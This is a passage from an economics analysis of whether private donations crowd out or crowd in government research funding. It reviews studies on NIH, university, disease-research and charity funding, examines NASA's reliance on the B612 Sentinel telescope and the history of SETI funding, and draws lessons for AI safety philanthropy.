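*Government growth and private contributions to charity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper by Garrett and Rhine, instead uses national totals over time to test whether past donations help predict government spending, and the reverse. In some categories, it found signs that donations displaced public money. National totals avoid the flagship problem because money that moves from one charity to another stays in the total. But donations can predict a spending cut without causing it. If donors learn in the spring that a legislature plans to cut a programme in the autumn, their gifts will rise before the cut.

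### Foundations and research agencies

The closest test for research is a small study by Drysdale (2015), *Crowding Out in Public and Private Funding for Medical Research*, an undergraduate honours thesis from New York University. It compared the spending of 16 institutes of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2003 to 2012 with total foundation grants for the diseases each institute studies. For example, Drysdale paired the cancer institute with foundation grants for cancer.

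Drysdale tested whether an institute received a larger or smaller share of the NIH budget, in the same year or the next, when its disease area received a larger share of foundation money. Using shares instead of dollar amounts removes the effects of inflation and changes in the total NIH budget. But it would not detect crowding in if a foundation campaign persuaded Congress to expand every institute by the same percentage, because the shares would stay the same.

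All four estimates of the effect on NIH funding are positive, very small and not statistically significant. In the largest, when an area's share of foundation health giving rose by one percentage point, its share of NIH funding rose by about 0.006 of a point, or less than $2 million of an annual NIH budget of around $29 billion. The thesis's averages, converted into dollars, suggest that the NIH took away no more than about 20 cents for each foundation dollar, if the statistics are sound.

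That limit is doubtful, partly because Drysdale used no instrumental variable, so a discovery that attracted both NIH and foundation money could hide real crowding out. Drysdale also matched foundation grants to research areas only roughly. Those grants ranged from about $40,000 to $904 million a year per area, and errors in sorting such uneven grants tend to push an estimate towards zero. The results tables also contain copying mistakes. In the same-year tests, the figures for individual institutes are identical whether Drysdale was explaining NIH spending or foundation giving, which cannot be right. The main coefficients differ between the tables, but the mistakes make them hard to trust fully.

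A null result would not be surprising. The average institute spent $1.56 billion a year, about 27 times as much as foundations gave to the same diseases. Congress sets each institute's budget, mostly by adjusting the previous year's, and is unlikely to cut it because foundations gave another $10 million. If an institute did respond to foundation giving, it would probably move money between its own projects, which would not change its total spending.

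More recent evidence comes from a change in accounting rules that, from 2001, required American public universities to publish much fuller financial statements, as private universities already did. In *Financial Disclosure by Contractors and Government Funding Allocation*, Chi (2026) compared the two groups before and after the change. Federal research grants to public universities fell by 8% to 16% relative to private ones, which Chi attributes partly to closer monitoring of costs. Federal grants also became more responsive to the private donations and state grants a university had received earlier. Chi suggests that donors with inside knowledge react to the new statements, and that federal agencies then learn from the donors' behavior.

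If Chi is right, the model's signalling effect occurs in real research funding, which points towards crowding in. But the evidence is indirect. The accounting rule gave Chi an outside change in disclosure, but not in donations. Donors may notice a strong department a year or two before federal reviewers do, and the later grants would then have come anyway. The test also concerns which universities win grants. If an agency with a fixed budget favours universities with generous donors, it must give less to others, so its total research spending stays the same.

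### Governments responding to other governments' research money

The best test of how public research funders respond to outside money is a study of disease research, where the outside money came from the US government. *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good* (Kyle, Ridley and Zhang, 2018) uses data on spending by 398 funders in 41 countries on research into 15 infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014. Of the funders, 259 were government agencies and the rest were foundations and other nonprofits. The United States paid for 59% of the research. The results of US-funded research are available to everyone, so other governments have a clear opportunity to free ride.

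Their instrument is the share of seats on the congressional committees that set the US budget held by members from states with many research universities. These members tend to want more money for research, and US spending on disease research rises when they hold more of the seats. The French and Brazilian governments don't choose who sits on those committees, so any later change in their own spending is more likely to be a response to the American money.

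Without the instrument, spending by the US and other governments rose together. Using the instrument, Kyle and colleagues found that a 10% increase in US spending on a disease led other governments to cut theirs by about 3% the following year. The cut was about 2% when they included foundations and nonprofits along with the other governments.

If the US pays for half of the research on a disease, so that it and everyone else each spend $100 million, an extra $10 million from the US leads the others to cut $2 million to $3 million, a response coefficient of −0.2 to −0.3. The world total rises by $7 million to $8 million, or 70 to 80 cents for each extra dollar the US spends. If the US share is 59% instead, the others have less money to cut, and the net gain is 79 to 86 cents.

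Governments rarely started or stopped funding research on a disease in response to US spending. Nearly all of the adjustment came from funders already supporting research on that disease, and those with many patients at home responded most. Brazil may be an example of this over a longer period. HIV caused about 100 times as much illness there as dengue and Chagas disease, but the Brazilian government spent more on research into those two. Kyle and colleagues suggest that large US spending on HIV allowed countries such as Brazil to concentrate on other diseases that mattered locally. They cannot tell whether this is free riding or a sensible division of labour. The diseases that governments move away from lose funding in either case, but a donor who also values research on dengue has lost much less than the coefficient implies.

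The estimate is less secure than it might appear from the 27,195 observations in the analysis of government agencies, because the instrument, the make-up of the committees, is the same for every disease in a given year and so has only a handful of distinct values. Any other event that affected many governments at about the same time could distort the result, and the period includes the financial crisis and the European spending cuts that followed. Kyle and colleagues control for each country's national income, which helps, but governments do not cut research exactly in line with income. The effect also became smaller and lost statistical significance when they allowed governments two years to respond instead of one, though a lasting change in priorities should not fade so quickly.

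### Health aid

Heutel mentions a common worry that large gifts to global health, including those from the Gates Foundation, lead governments in poor countries to spend less of their own money on health. Lu and colleagues (2010) tested this in the Lancet with data on developing countries from 1995 to 2006. They estimated that each dollar of health aid given to a government reduced its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14, while aid given to nongovernmental organisations increased government health spending.

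Other researchers soon disputed the data. Many poor countries report their health spending badly or not at all, so Lu and colleagues had to estimate many of the missing figures. Batniji and Bendavid (2012), in PLoS Medicine, reanalysed the data and found that the displacement was not robust once they removed outlying and unreliable observations. Errors in reported aid can also distort the results, because a government's own spending is calculated as its total health spending minus the aid it received. If a donor reports $10 million of aid that never arrived, the government's own spending appears $10 million too low, which looks the same as full crowding out.

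The difference between the two kinds of aid makes sense even if the exact numbers are wrong. A finance ministry can easily cut the budget of a health ministry that has received a large grant. This is harder when a separate charity has the money and spends it on things the health ministry was not going to buy. Most AI safety donations go to nonprofits, universities and individual researchers, so they more closely resemble the second kind.

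### From university budgets to a new research field

The university studies have the largest and most precise-looking estimates of crowding out, but they are a poor guide to whether governments would free ride on AI safety donors, partly because of the amounts involved. If donors gave $1 billion to AI safety and the coefficient were −0.71, governments would have to cut $710 million. A public body with a budget in the tens of millions cannot lose that much. Most of the displacement would have to come from future budgets, and no study of universities measures that.

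State university funding is also unusually easy for legislators to cut. Donors and the legislature fund the same institution, often the same salaries and buildings, and legislators can see the gifts in its accounts. If they cut too much, the university can raise tuition fees. CAISI's budget doesn't show a foundation's grant to a university laboratory, even if the laboratory is working on the same problem. The university estimates would be more relevant if donors began paying for CAISI's staff or computers, or built a testing centre that ran the same tests.

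State legislators also learn very little from gifts to a university. They have known the institution for decades, and a new library paid for by an alumnus does not change their view of it. Officials know far less about a new research field, so donors' decisions and the work they fund can change officials' views more. Similarly, Heutel found that public grants brought in more private donations for young charities than for old ones, probably because donors knew less about the young ones. If officials learn from donors in the same way, the university estimates will be too negative for a new field.

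The disease study is a better guide because it concerns research with published results, and one funder provides more than half of the money, much as a few large donors do in AI safety. It suggests that public funders who already work on a problem cut back by 20 to 30 cents for each outside dollar, and that outside money rarely decides whether a government enters a field. The match is imperfect, though. Governments may trust a foundation less than another government to keep paying, and so be less willing to rely on its money. Almost every government also already understood that malaria was a serious problem, so US spending could do little to persuade them, while AI safety donors hope to do much more persuading.

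All of these studies also measure government responses over only a few years. They would miss a government that opened a research programme ten years after donors trained its first scientists, or one that stayed out of the field for ten years because donors were already funding it. Both possibilities are central to the disagreement about AI safety funding.

Foundations could produce better evidence from their own records. Many score proposals and fund those above a cutoff. Proposals just above and just below the cutoff are nearly equal in quality, so if researchers who narrowly won grants later received less public money than those who narrowly lost, the foundation's grant would be the most likely cause. A foundation could follow both groups for ten years at little expense. Like the university studies, though, this comparison would not show whether total public spending on the field fell,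 because public money that a winner loses may go to someone else in it.

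## Studies of public research funding's effect on private funding

People who argue that donations increase government research spending often cite studies of the reverse effect, which is how private funders respond when the government spends more. Economists have studied that question for longer and with better data, and for university research they have mostly found crowding in, meaning that private funders spend more too. These studies measure the change in private spending per public dollar, so their figures are not response coefficients. They help here only if governments would increase spending for the same reasons private funders do, and a congressional committee's reasons may be quite different from a foundation board's.

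### Federal money at universities

*Does Federal Funding "Crowd In" Private Funding of Science?* (Diamond, 1999) compared total government and private spending on science in the United States and found no sign that federal money had crowded out private money. Diamond called the estimates preliminary and did not correct for other factors that might have raised both totals.

Abigail Payne's 2001 study used instrumental variables for federal research funding. According to *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2009), Payne's main result for the years after 1980 was that each extra federal research dollar raised private donations to research universities by 64 to 68 cents. Donations fell by 9 cents per federal dollar at universities whose highest degree is a master's, and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges.

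Blume-Kohout and colleagues studied all non-federal money for life sciences research at 272 universities from 1998 to 2006. Their instrument uses the separate budgets that Congress sets for the NIH's institutes. Suppose a university got 80% of its NIH money from the cancer institute in 1997 and 20% from the eye institute. If Congress then raises the cancer budget by 10% and the eye budget by 5%, the university's predicted NIH funding rises by 9%. The prediction depends only on the university's old specialties and the budgets Congress sets, so later changes at the university, such as hiring a new dean, cannot affect it.

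With this instrument, an extra federal dollar increased non-federal funding by 33 cents the following year. The raw association was larger, at 47 cents, which suggests that strong universities attract both kinds of money anyway. The effect was largest where federal money had been scarce.

| Universities | Non-federal money per extra federal dollar |
|---|---|
| All 272 | $0.33 |
| Lowest third by federal funding in 1998 | $0.91 |
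| Middle third | $0.54 |
| Highest third | $0.21 |
| Ranked in the national top 50 | $0.19 |
| All others | $0.46 |

The figure for the highest third is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Blume-Kohout and colleagues also estimated the effect in percentages, which limited them to the 179 universities with both kinds of funding every year, and the effect disappeared. They had doubts about that version, but the 33-cent figure does depend partly on the method of comparison.

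A larger problem is that "non-federal" money includes the university's own. Murray explains that the official category for universities' own spending includes cost sharing and overheads that grants do not fully cover. If a university receives a federal grant of $1 million and has to spend $150,000 of its own money on laboratory space and administration, non-federal spending rises by 15 cents per federal dollar, although no outside funder has given anything. *How the American Research University Survives* (Brown and Guile, 2026) reports that universities' own research spending rose from 38 to 46 cents per federal dollar, and that by 2023 they were spending $8 billion a year more than in 2013.

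*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) examined each outside source of funding separately and excluded the universities' own money. It used data from 2010 to 2014 on 3,460 university fields, which are roughly departments. When federal funding of a field rose by 1%, nonprofit funding rose by 0.41%, industry funding by 0.47%, and state and local funding by 0.22%.

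Those percentages correspond to small dollar amounts. For an average life sciences field at a public university, Lanahan and colleagues calculate that an extra $224,000 of federal money is associated with $12,800 more from nonprofits and $8,900 more from industry. That is about 10 cents per federal dollar, including 6 cents from nonprofits. Blume-Kohout and colleagues had found 41 cents per federal dollar at public universities. The periods and methods differ, but I expect the universities' own money explains much of the gap.

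In mathematics and computer science, the field most relevant to AI, Lanahan and colleagues found no reliable effect overall. In the departments with the most research money, however, a 1% rise in federal funding was associated with a rise of 1.06% in nonprofit funding and 1.21% in industry funding. They describe this as "over a 1:1 return on federal funding", but the ratio compares percentages, not dollars. The nonprofit increase would be less than 5 cents per federal dollar, because nonprofits fund far less computing research than the federal government does.

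Even the percentages are questionable. Nonprofit funding was zero in 30% of the observations, and Lanahan and colleagues replaced each zero with $1 to take logarithms. An increase in a department's funding from nothing to $50,000 then counts as 50,000-fold growth. Blume-Kohout and colleagues had rejected this method because the results depended heavily on the number that replaced the zeros. The instruments, which are past funding levels, also failed a standard validity test. Lanahan and colleagues say the test is unreliable with so many instruments, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

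Their paper also has one estimate of how private funding affects public funding. When a field's nonprofit funding rose, its state and local funding rose slightly, an effect roughly a tenth the size of that of federal funding. Nonprofits and state and local governments provide similar amounts overall, so each nonprofit dollar was associated with about 2 cents more state and local money. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the others, and a promising department could easily attract both kinds of funder.

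### When federal money falls

Private funding attracted by an increase in public funding does not necessarily fall when public funding is cut. *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2015) estimates that each federal dollar brought in 26 cents from other sources between 1998 and 2003, while the NIH budget was doubling. From 2006, when federal grants were harder to win, the more research-intensive universities used other money to keep their research spending steady. Less research-intensive institutions could not, and their total spending fell.

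Babina, He and colleagues, in *The Color of Money*, similarly found that when the federal share of a researcher's funding falls, the private share rises to offset it. But the private share can rise without any new private funding. If a researcher with $60,000 of federal money and $40,000 of private money loses $20,000 of the federal money, the private share rises from 40% to 50%.

### Where science donors put their money

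Donors may also favour the same fields as the government without responding to it. Murray compared gifts of more than $10 million to leading universities in 2005–11 with federal research funding in 2008. Medicine received 57% of the gift money and 35% of the federal funding. The physical sciences, mathematics and computer science together received 4% of the gift money and 14% of the federal funding. Murray concludes that most donors add to fields that are already well funded and few look for gaps.

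Some donors are exceptions and support research that governments fund lightly or restrict. The Gates Foundation greatly increased the money for malaria research, which governments had funded only lightly. After the Bush administration restricted federal funding of human embryonic stem cell research in 2001, Harvard scientists raised more than $40 million from private donors. AI safety donors resemble these donors much more than they resemble the typical donor of a cancer building. Estimates from fields where donors joined a large public programme may therefore be a poor guide to AI safety, where donors arrived first.

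### Charities that stop raising money

Outside research funding, the best-known results show that government grants greatly reduce private donations. *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) studied 8,062 American social service charities from 1985 to 2002 and found that a $1,000 government grant reduced private donations to a charity by $727. The 2010 working paper put this crowding out at about 72%, and the published abstract rounds it to 75%.

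Donors themselves hardly reacted. Andreoni and Payne separated the total into two parts by estimating how much a grant reduces fundraising and how much each fundraising dollar brings in:

- The charity spent $137 less on fundraising, and at more than $5 raised per dollar spent, that cost it $772 in donations.
- Donors gave $45 more than the fall in fundraising would predict.

Charity managers seem to aim for a certain income and stop asking for donations once they reach it. They dislike fundraising, and rating agencies give lower ratings to charities that spend much on it.

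The total is less certain than the division into dollars suggests. Andreoni and Payne use the seniority of a state's members of Congress as an instrument for grants, but it predicts grants only moderately well. The margin of error around their main estimate is about 18 cents to $1.34 of lost donations per grant dollar. None of the charities they studied was a research organisation.

Canadian data show a similar pattern. Andreoni reports crowding out of close to 100%, with 64% of it due to reduced fundraising, while individuals who gave directly gave more after a government grant. Andreoni and Payne report in *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada* that part of the fall in donations came from other charities giving less. Organisations that give money away professionally have to compare many causes, as budget officials do, so their response may be a better guide to how governments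 would respond than that of individual donors.

British lottery grants, by contrast, raised the winning charities' total income, with signs of crowding in, especially at charities with incomes below £1 million. The gain lasted well beyond the year of the award. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications from 2002 to 2005 for grants of over £60,000. A panel scored the applications and then met to choose the winners. It sometimes picked the lower-scoring of two similar charities, so comparing winners with losers comes fairly close to an experiment.

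The purpose of the money may explain the difference. Lottery applicants usually asked for money to do something new, so a grant did not help pay for their existing work. A grant for ordinary running costs does help pay for existing work, so the manager can stop fundraising.

### A well-funded field that stops applying

Andreoni and Payne's result may also hold in reverse, with researchers who have generous donors no longer applying for public grants. This could matter a great deal for AI safety. Suppose a laboratory needs $3 million a year and gets $2 million from foundations and $1 million from the National Science Foundation. A foundation then offers another $1 million. The director dislikes writing federal applications as much as charity managers dislike fundraising, and so accepts the offer and stops applying.

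The effect on public spending depends on which competition the laboratory has left. If the agency had reserved the money for AI safety, another safety team wins it and the field loses no public funding. If the competition covered all of computer science, the next applicant probably works on something else. Public spending on safety then falls by $1 million in response to a $1 million gift, a response coefficient of −1. This happens without any official choosing to free ride or even noticing. After a few years, the programme manager may see few good safety proposals and conclude that the field doesn't need a larger programme.

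There is some indirect evidence that researchers switch funders in this way. Blume-Kohout and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that winning an NIH grant raised researchers' output only modestly and suggested that those who narrowly miss a grant find the money elsewhere. None of these studies measured whether foundation money reduces applications for public grants, although agencies and foundations could easily check by comparing their lists of applicants.

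The effect should be absent where a government pays its own staff to do the work, since nobody has to apply for funding. It should also be weaker when donors pay for a new project and the existing work still needs funding. A donor could require grantees to keep applying for public money, as Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments require charities to match part of a grant with new donations.

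### Whether a foundation's grant tells an agency anything

Payne suggests, as do Blume-Kohout and colleagues, that private funders treat a federal grant as a mark of quality. A donor usually can't tell whether the biologists at a little-known college are any good. NIH has experts review their proposal, so the donor can learn much of this from an award without paying for a review. This would explain why federal grants had the largest effect on non-federal funding at universities with little previous funding.

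The other results fit this explanation less well. Payne found crowding out at the less research-focused institutions, where a federal award should have been most informative. Lanahan and colleagues found larger percentage effects in departments that already had a lot of research money, whose quality was already well known. Blume-Kohout and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their results come from the signal or from federal money making universities more productive.

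A foundation's decision to fund a research team is usually a weak signal to a government agency considering the same team's proposal. The agency can ask its own reviewers, who will have read the proposal, whether it is good. The foundation's decision adds one more opinion, perhaps from people with less expertise, and the agency has little reason to give it much weight in an established field such as cancer biology.

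A new field is different because the agency may have few suitable reviewers. Someone who has made AI safety grants for five years may know which teams finish their projects and which results other researchers failed to reproduce, while a general computer science panel might not. But officials who lack the expertise to judge the research may also be unable to tell whether the foundation chooses its grants well, and they may suspect its staff of funding like-minded people.

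Even if a foundation grant is a convincing signal, it mostly helps an agency choose between applicants. This can explain Chi's finding that federal grants followed earlier private donations, but it does not enlarge the agency's budget. A larger budget requires persuading senior officials or legislators that the field deserves more money, and one team's foundation grant is poor evidence of that. Murray suggests that agencies could also learn from donors' experiments with ways of choosing and organising research. That could make public spending more effective without increasing it.

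### Equipment and other shared costs

Blume-Kohout and colleagues' other explanation is that federal money pays for equipment and skills that later projects can use. For example, once a university has an expensive microscope, a foundation can fund an experiment without buying one. This explanation applies to philanthropy's effect on government funding much better than the signal explanation does, because a microscope bought by a foundation is just as useful for an experiment funded by a government agency.

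In one of Murray's two examples, David Koch gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $100 million for cancer research in 2007, half of it towards a new building. The new institute had core funding from the National Cancer Institute for shared facilities, and its faculty held many other federal grants. But MIT had had a cancer centre since 1969, so much of that public money would surely have come without the gift.

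The Allen Telescope Array in California, built to search for signals from other civilisations, had less secure public support. Paul Allen and Nathan Myhrvold gave more than $30 million for the telescope, while the National Science Foundation and the state of California traditionally paid to operate the observatory. The donors' equipment gave public agencies something to fund but did not oblige them to continue. In 2008 California cut its support because of a budget deficit, and federal funding fell because the telescope had not performed as well as expected. Allen gave more money after these cuts.

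### From private funders back to governments

In these studies, donors to universities mostly did not cut their giving when federal research money rose, as they should have if public and private research dollars were perfect substitutes. This gives some reason to doubt the strongest prediction of crowding out. Officials may likewise see donated research as different from the research they would fund. But donors can give more as soon as they want to, whereas an agency that wants to add to a donor's project has to take the money from another programme or wait for a larger appropriation. The same degree of interest could therefore lead a foundation to spend much more while leaving an agency's total budget unchanged.

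The relative size of the funders also affects how they respond to each other. In the life sciences example, a field gets about nine times as much federal money as nonprofit money. Nonprofits could hardly miss a 1% rise in federal funding, because it equals about 9% of their own, but federal officials could easily overlook a 9% rise in nonprofit giving. AI safety does not have this imbalance, so officials there may raise or cut spending more in response to philanthropy than the university data suggest.

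These studies may also affect government spending by changing how officials expect donors to respond. A treasury official who believes that a public research dollar will attract another 33 cents of private money has more reason to spend it. An official who has read Andreoni and Payne's work on charities may instead expect that dollar to displace 75 cents of private money, and leave the field to its existing donors.

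## Private money as a reason for government to hold back

Budget studies can show that a government spent less where donors gave more, but they rarely show why. The reasons sometimes appear in hearings, agreements and agencies' replies to their advisers. The best-documented case here is the search for dangerous asteroids, in which NASA relied for several years on a privately funded space telescope that was never launched.

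For private money to hold back a public programme, a charity or donor must first announce a programme to do work the government might otherwise do. An official must then learn of it and rely on it or cite it when deciding what to spend. Finally, the government must cut, delay or never start something it would otherwise have paid for.

The announcement and the official's knowledge of it are easy to document, because press releases, signed agreements and testimony are public. It is harder to establish that the official relied on the announcement, because officials do not always give their real reasons. "Donors already pay for that" is a polite way to refuse a request the official dislikes anyway, so a budget paper written before the decision is better evidence than a remark made after it. The effect on public spending is hardest to establish, because it depends on what the government would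 have done without the donors. Evidence that would help includes a public plan that predates the private one, a change to that plan after the announcement, and a return to it if the private programme collapses.

### The Sentinel telescope

In 2005 Congress gave NASA until 2020 to find 90% of the asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across that pass near Earth. Many are too dark to spot easily from the ground, but sunlight warms them, so an infrared telescope in space can find them much faster. In 2010 the National Research Council said NASA lacked the resources to meet the deadline. NASA's Office of Inspector General reports in *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) that the council recommended a space telescope if speed mattered most and large ground telescopes if saving money did.

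The B612 Foundation, a Californian charity led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced in June 2012 that it would use donations to build a space telescope called Sentinel, at an estimated cost of $450 million. NASA signed a ten-year agreement to give technical advice and let B612 use its tracking stations in return for the telescope's data. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Terminates Space Act Agreement with B612 Foundation for Sentinel Spacecraft*, B612 was to start its contract with the builder in November 2012, complete two design reviews over the next two years and launch in December 2016.

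In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The next month, the House science committee called NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, to a hearing. In *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, he said that ground telescopes can search only at night and in good weather, and that only a telescope in space could overcome these limits, which was the idea behind Sentinel. He also described a small infrared instrument that NASA hoped to put on someone else's satellite, but he proposed no dedicated NASA spacecraft for the survey. When Congress pressed the point that year, Bolden said of B612 that "they are doing what we need to do", but added that nobody should expect it to save the planet, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*.

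The committee held a second hearing in April, on private efforts, and members reacted to Sentinel in opposite ways. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican, congratulated Lu "for not using taxpayer dollars", and Courthouse News reported that the committee shied away from pledging public money. The Republican chairman, Lamar Smith, said that "we can't afford duplication", according to the House Science Committee's *Private Companies Can Play Key Role Tracking Asteroids*. Smith was speaking about the whole effort against asteroids, not Sentinel specifically, but an official could have used the same words to argue for leaving the telescope to donors.

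In *Committee Democrats Discuss Need to Detect and Prepare for Near-Earth Objects* (2013), Democrats on the House Science Committee objected to relying on donors. Eddie Bernice Johnson said the government now had to hope that private groups would do what it was "apparently unwilling to pay for". Donna Edwards asked what would happen if the donations did not come through. Johnson's complaint also implies that the government was unwilling to pay before donors stepped in, in which case Sentinel filled a gap that would have existed anyway.

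Donations to B612 fell far short of its target of $30 million to $40 million a year. It raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. At the 2013 rate, paying for Sentinel would have taken about 280 years.

In July 2014 the Small Bodies Assessment Group (SBAG), which advises NASA on asteroids and comets, warned that reliance on Sentinel had delayed the agency's work on its own telescope. The group's chair took the warning to a NASA advisory subcommittee that September (Chabot, 2014). NASA replied that relying on the private sector "has not advanced our progress" and that it was re-examining the approach in 2015. The warning and reply are both in the *Archive of SBAG Findings*. In August 2015 NASA told B612 that it was ending the agreement.

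This reply is good evidence that NASA relied on Sentinel, because the agency had strong reason to deny it and did not. It is much weaker evidence of a delay. NASA said that relying on Sentinel had not helped, but it did not say that it would otherwise have built a telescope.

Mark Sykes, a member of the team proposing a rival public telescope, was more definite. In Scientific American's *NASA Drops Partnership with Private Asteroid Hunt*, he blamed "the promise of something for free" for keeping NASA from a critical investment. Sykes's team stood to gain if NASA gave up on Sentinel. The advisory group also had some stake in the outcome, since its steering committee included a scientist from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre behind the rival telescope.

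### What became of the public telescope

Sentinel's rival was the Near-Earth Object Camera, or NEOCam, an infrared telescope project led by the astronomer Amy Mainzer. NEOCam's history is the main reason to doubt that Sentinel did much harm.

| Year | Sentinel (private) | NEOCam (public) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 and 2010 | Not yet announced | Proposed to NASA, not built |
| 2012 | Announced; NASA signs the agreement | No competition to enter |
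| 2013 | Raises $1.6 million | No competition to enter |
| 2015 | NASA ends the agreement | One of five finalists |
| 2017 | | Loses to two other missions |
| 2019 | | NASA decides to build it |
| 2022 | | NASA cuts its funding by over 30% |
| 2027 | | Earliest launch, in September |

NASA's Discovery programme, which selects relatively low-cost planetary missions for their scientific value, had rejected NEOCam twice before Sentinel could have been a reason. In 2019 SpaceNews covered a report that found a bias against planetary defence missions there, partly because the astronomers' ten-year list of priorities did not mention planetary defence. A telescope meant mainly to protect people from asteroids could therefore lose to a mission with more interesting science, whatever donors did.

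NASA opened no round of its Discovery competition between 2010 and November 2014, so NEOCam had no competition to enter for most of the time that NASA was relying on Sentinel. Sentinel could have delayed NEOCam in those years only if NASA would otherwise have ordered a telescope directly, outside the competition. NASA did that in 2019, so it was possible, but there is no sign that NASA had such a plan in 2012.

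NASA also had little money to order a spacecraft directly. According to the Inspector General, its asteroid programme had a budget of $20 million a year in 2011–13 and $40 million in 2014, so a $450 million spacecraft would have cost 11 times the programme's largest annual budget. NASA told its advisers that appropriations did not support buying a space telescope. It is hard to argue that donors had made NASA complacent about asteroids in general, because its spending on them rose tenfold between 2009 and 2014 and doubled while B612 was raising money. The programme was also helping to fund NEOCam's development during those years.

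Still, a lack of appropriations does not rule out free riding. Congress might have provided no money because NASA did not ask for any, and NASA might not have asked because it expected Sentinel to do the work. The agency's plans do not show whether this happened, because the Inspector General found that the asteroid programme had no integrated plan or cost estimates and that its managers could not identify the resources they needed. NASA's internal drafts of its budget requests for 2014 to 2016 would be better evidence, especially if one included a telescope that a later draft left out.

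Sentinel's failure provides a rough test. If the promise of a free telescope had held NASA back, NASA should have acted soon after it stopped believing the promise. On 30 September 2015, weeks after ending the agreement, it named NEOCam a Discovery finalist. But in 2017 it chose two other missions, Psyche and Lucy, and gave NEOCam only another year of study money. In its *B612 Response to National Science and Technology Council report*, the B612 Foundation welcomed that money and argued that an infrared telescope was needed alongside those on the ground. NASA did not commit to building the telescope until September 2019, according to The Space Review's *One scientist's 15-year (and counting) quest to save Earth from asteroid impacts*.

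Delays continued long after NASA had stopped relying on donors. The agency renamed the telescope NEO Surveyor. It then cut the telescope's funding by more than 30% in 2022, which delayed the project by at least two years, according to the National Space Society. By May 2025 astronomers had found only 44% of the asteroids that Congress wanted found by 2020, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). A year later engineers were still assembling and testing the spacecraft, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026).

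NASA's agreement with B612 lasted about three years, so Sentinel can explain at most about three years of a wait that began in 2006. Low priority and tight budgets explain most of the rest. Sentinel could still plausibly have caused a shorter delay. The Chelyabinsk explosion gave NASA an unusually good opportunity to ask Congress for a telescope, but at the hearing that followed, Bolden pointed to Sentinel, which donors were supposed to pay for.

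### Promises instead of gifts

If Sentinel did cause a delay, it was through a promise of money, since donors gave very little. In the earlier model, an official subtracts donors' gifts from what a field needs. An official who believes an announcement of private funding may subtract that money too, even if nobody has given it.

The response coefficient can then fall well below −1. Suppose NASA would have spent $10 million on early design work for its own telescope in 2012 and 2013, but held back because it expected Sentinel. Donors gave B612 about $2.8 million in those years, so the coefficient would be about −3.6, and each donated dollar would have reduced total spending on the asteroid search by about $2.60. The $10 million is hypothetical, but the example shows why announcing an ambitious project that then fails can do more harm than a large gift that arrives.

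The promise also tied up some public money. NASA had agreed to provide help worth roughly $30 million if B612 met its milestones. When NASA ended the agreement, it said it could no longer afford to hold funds in reserve for the project.

Milestones can limit this kind of harm, but only if the agency acts when its partner misses them. B612 missed its first in November 2012, and NASA waited almost three years to act. Acting is difficult partly because an agency cannot easily tell a slow fundraiser from a failed one. Lu (2015), in *B612 Official Statement to NASA Following Canceled Space Agreement Act*, said that funding for large private space projects has always been hard to predict, and promised to continue.

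AI safety donors mostly make grants to existing researchers, who either receive the money or don't, so officials have fewer chances to rely on a promise that isn't kept. The closest equivalent to Sentinel would be a foundation that announces a national centre for testing AI models, signs an agreement with CAISI and then fails to raise the money. In the meantime, CAISI might have decided not to ask for its own testing centre.

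### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has depended on donors for three decades, while the US government has paid almost nothing. The government stopped funding SETI before donors took over, so its low spending alone doesn't show that it was free riding on them.

NASA began a search for radio signals from other civilisations in October 1992. A year later Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada ridiculed it as the "Great Martian Chase", and the Senate removed the $12.3 million programme from an $87 billion spending bill, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Sankaran (1994), in *Private Money Keeps Hunt for ETs Alive*, reported that the search would continue under the name Project Phoenix with many of the same people. Project Phoenix ran from 1995 to 2004 entirely on donations, according to the SETI Institute, the nonprofit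 that carried it out. Because donors stepped in after the government cut its funding, this was rescue giving, though it can look like crowding out.

Donations could still have kept the government from returning. Between 1993 and 2019, NASA and the National Science Foundation made nine grants for actual searches, totaling $4.7 million, according to *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019). Over the same period, the field received three private contributions of more than $10 million each. One paid for Paul Allen's telescope array, and another was the technology investor Yuri Milner's pledge of $100 million over ten years.

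Some supporters of the search think that this money has given officials an excuse not to fund it. Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* describes an "erroneous perception" that the work will go ahead without NASA, and points out that Milner's programme had spent far less than its pledge. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) also argues that the field deserves federal money whether or not private money is available. These are researchers' impressions of what officials believe, and researchers who want public funding have a reason to play down private funding.

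Jill Tarter, who led NASA's search, gives a simpler explanation in Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018). Bryan warned the administration that NASA's budget would suffer if it asked for SETI money again, and people at headquarters stopped mentioning the subject. The threat would have been just as effective without any private donations.

In 2018, with Milner's programme under way, a House bill recommended that NASA spend $10 million a year on the search for two years. SETI researchers credited the proposal to Lamar Smith, the chairman who had warned about duplication at the asteroid hearing five years earlier. Johnson, who at that hearing had wanted the government to pay for asteroid detection rather than hope that donors would, now criticised Republicans for diverting money to "searching for space aliens". If donors' money had decided the matter, we would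 expect Smith to have opposed the SETI proposal and Johnson to have had some sympathy for it. More likely, each first judged whether the subject deserved public money. In the model's terms, *a*, the weight an official gives to the field, mattered more to them than *D*, the amount donors give.

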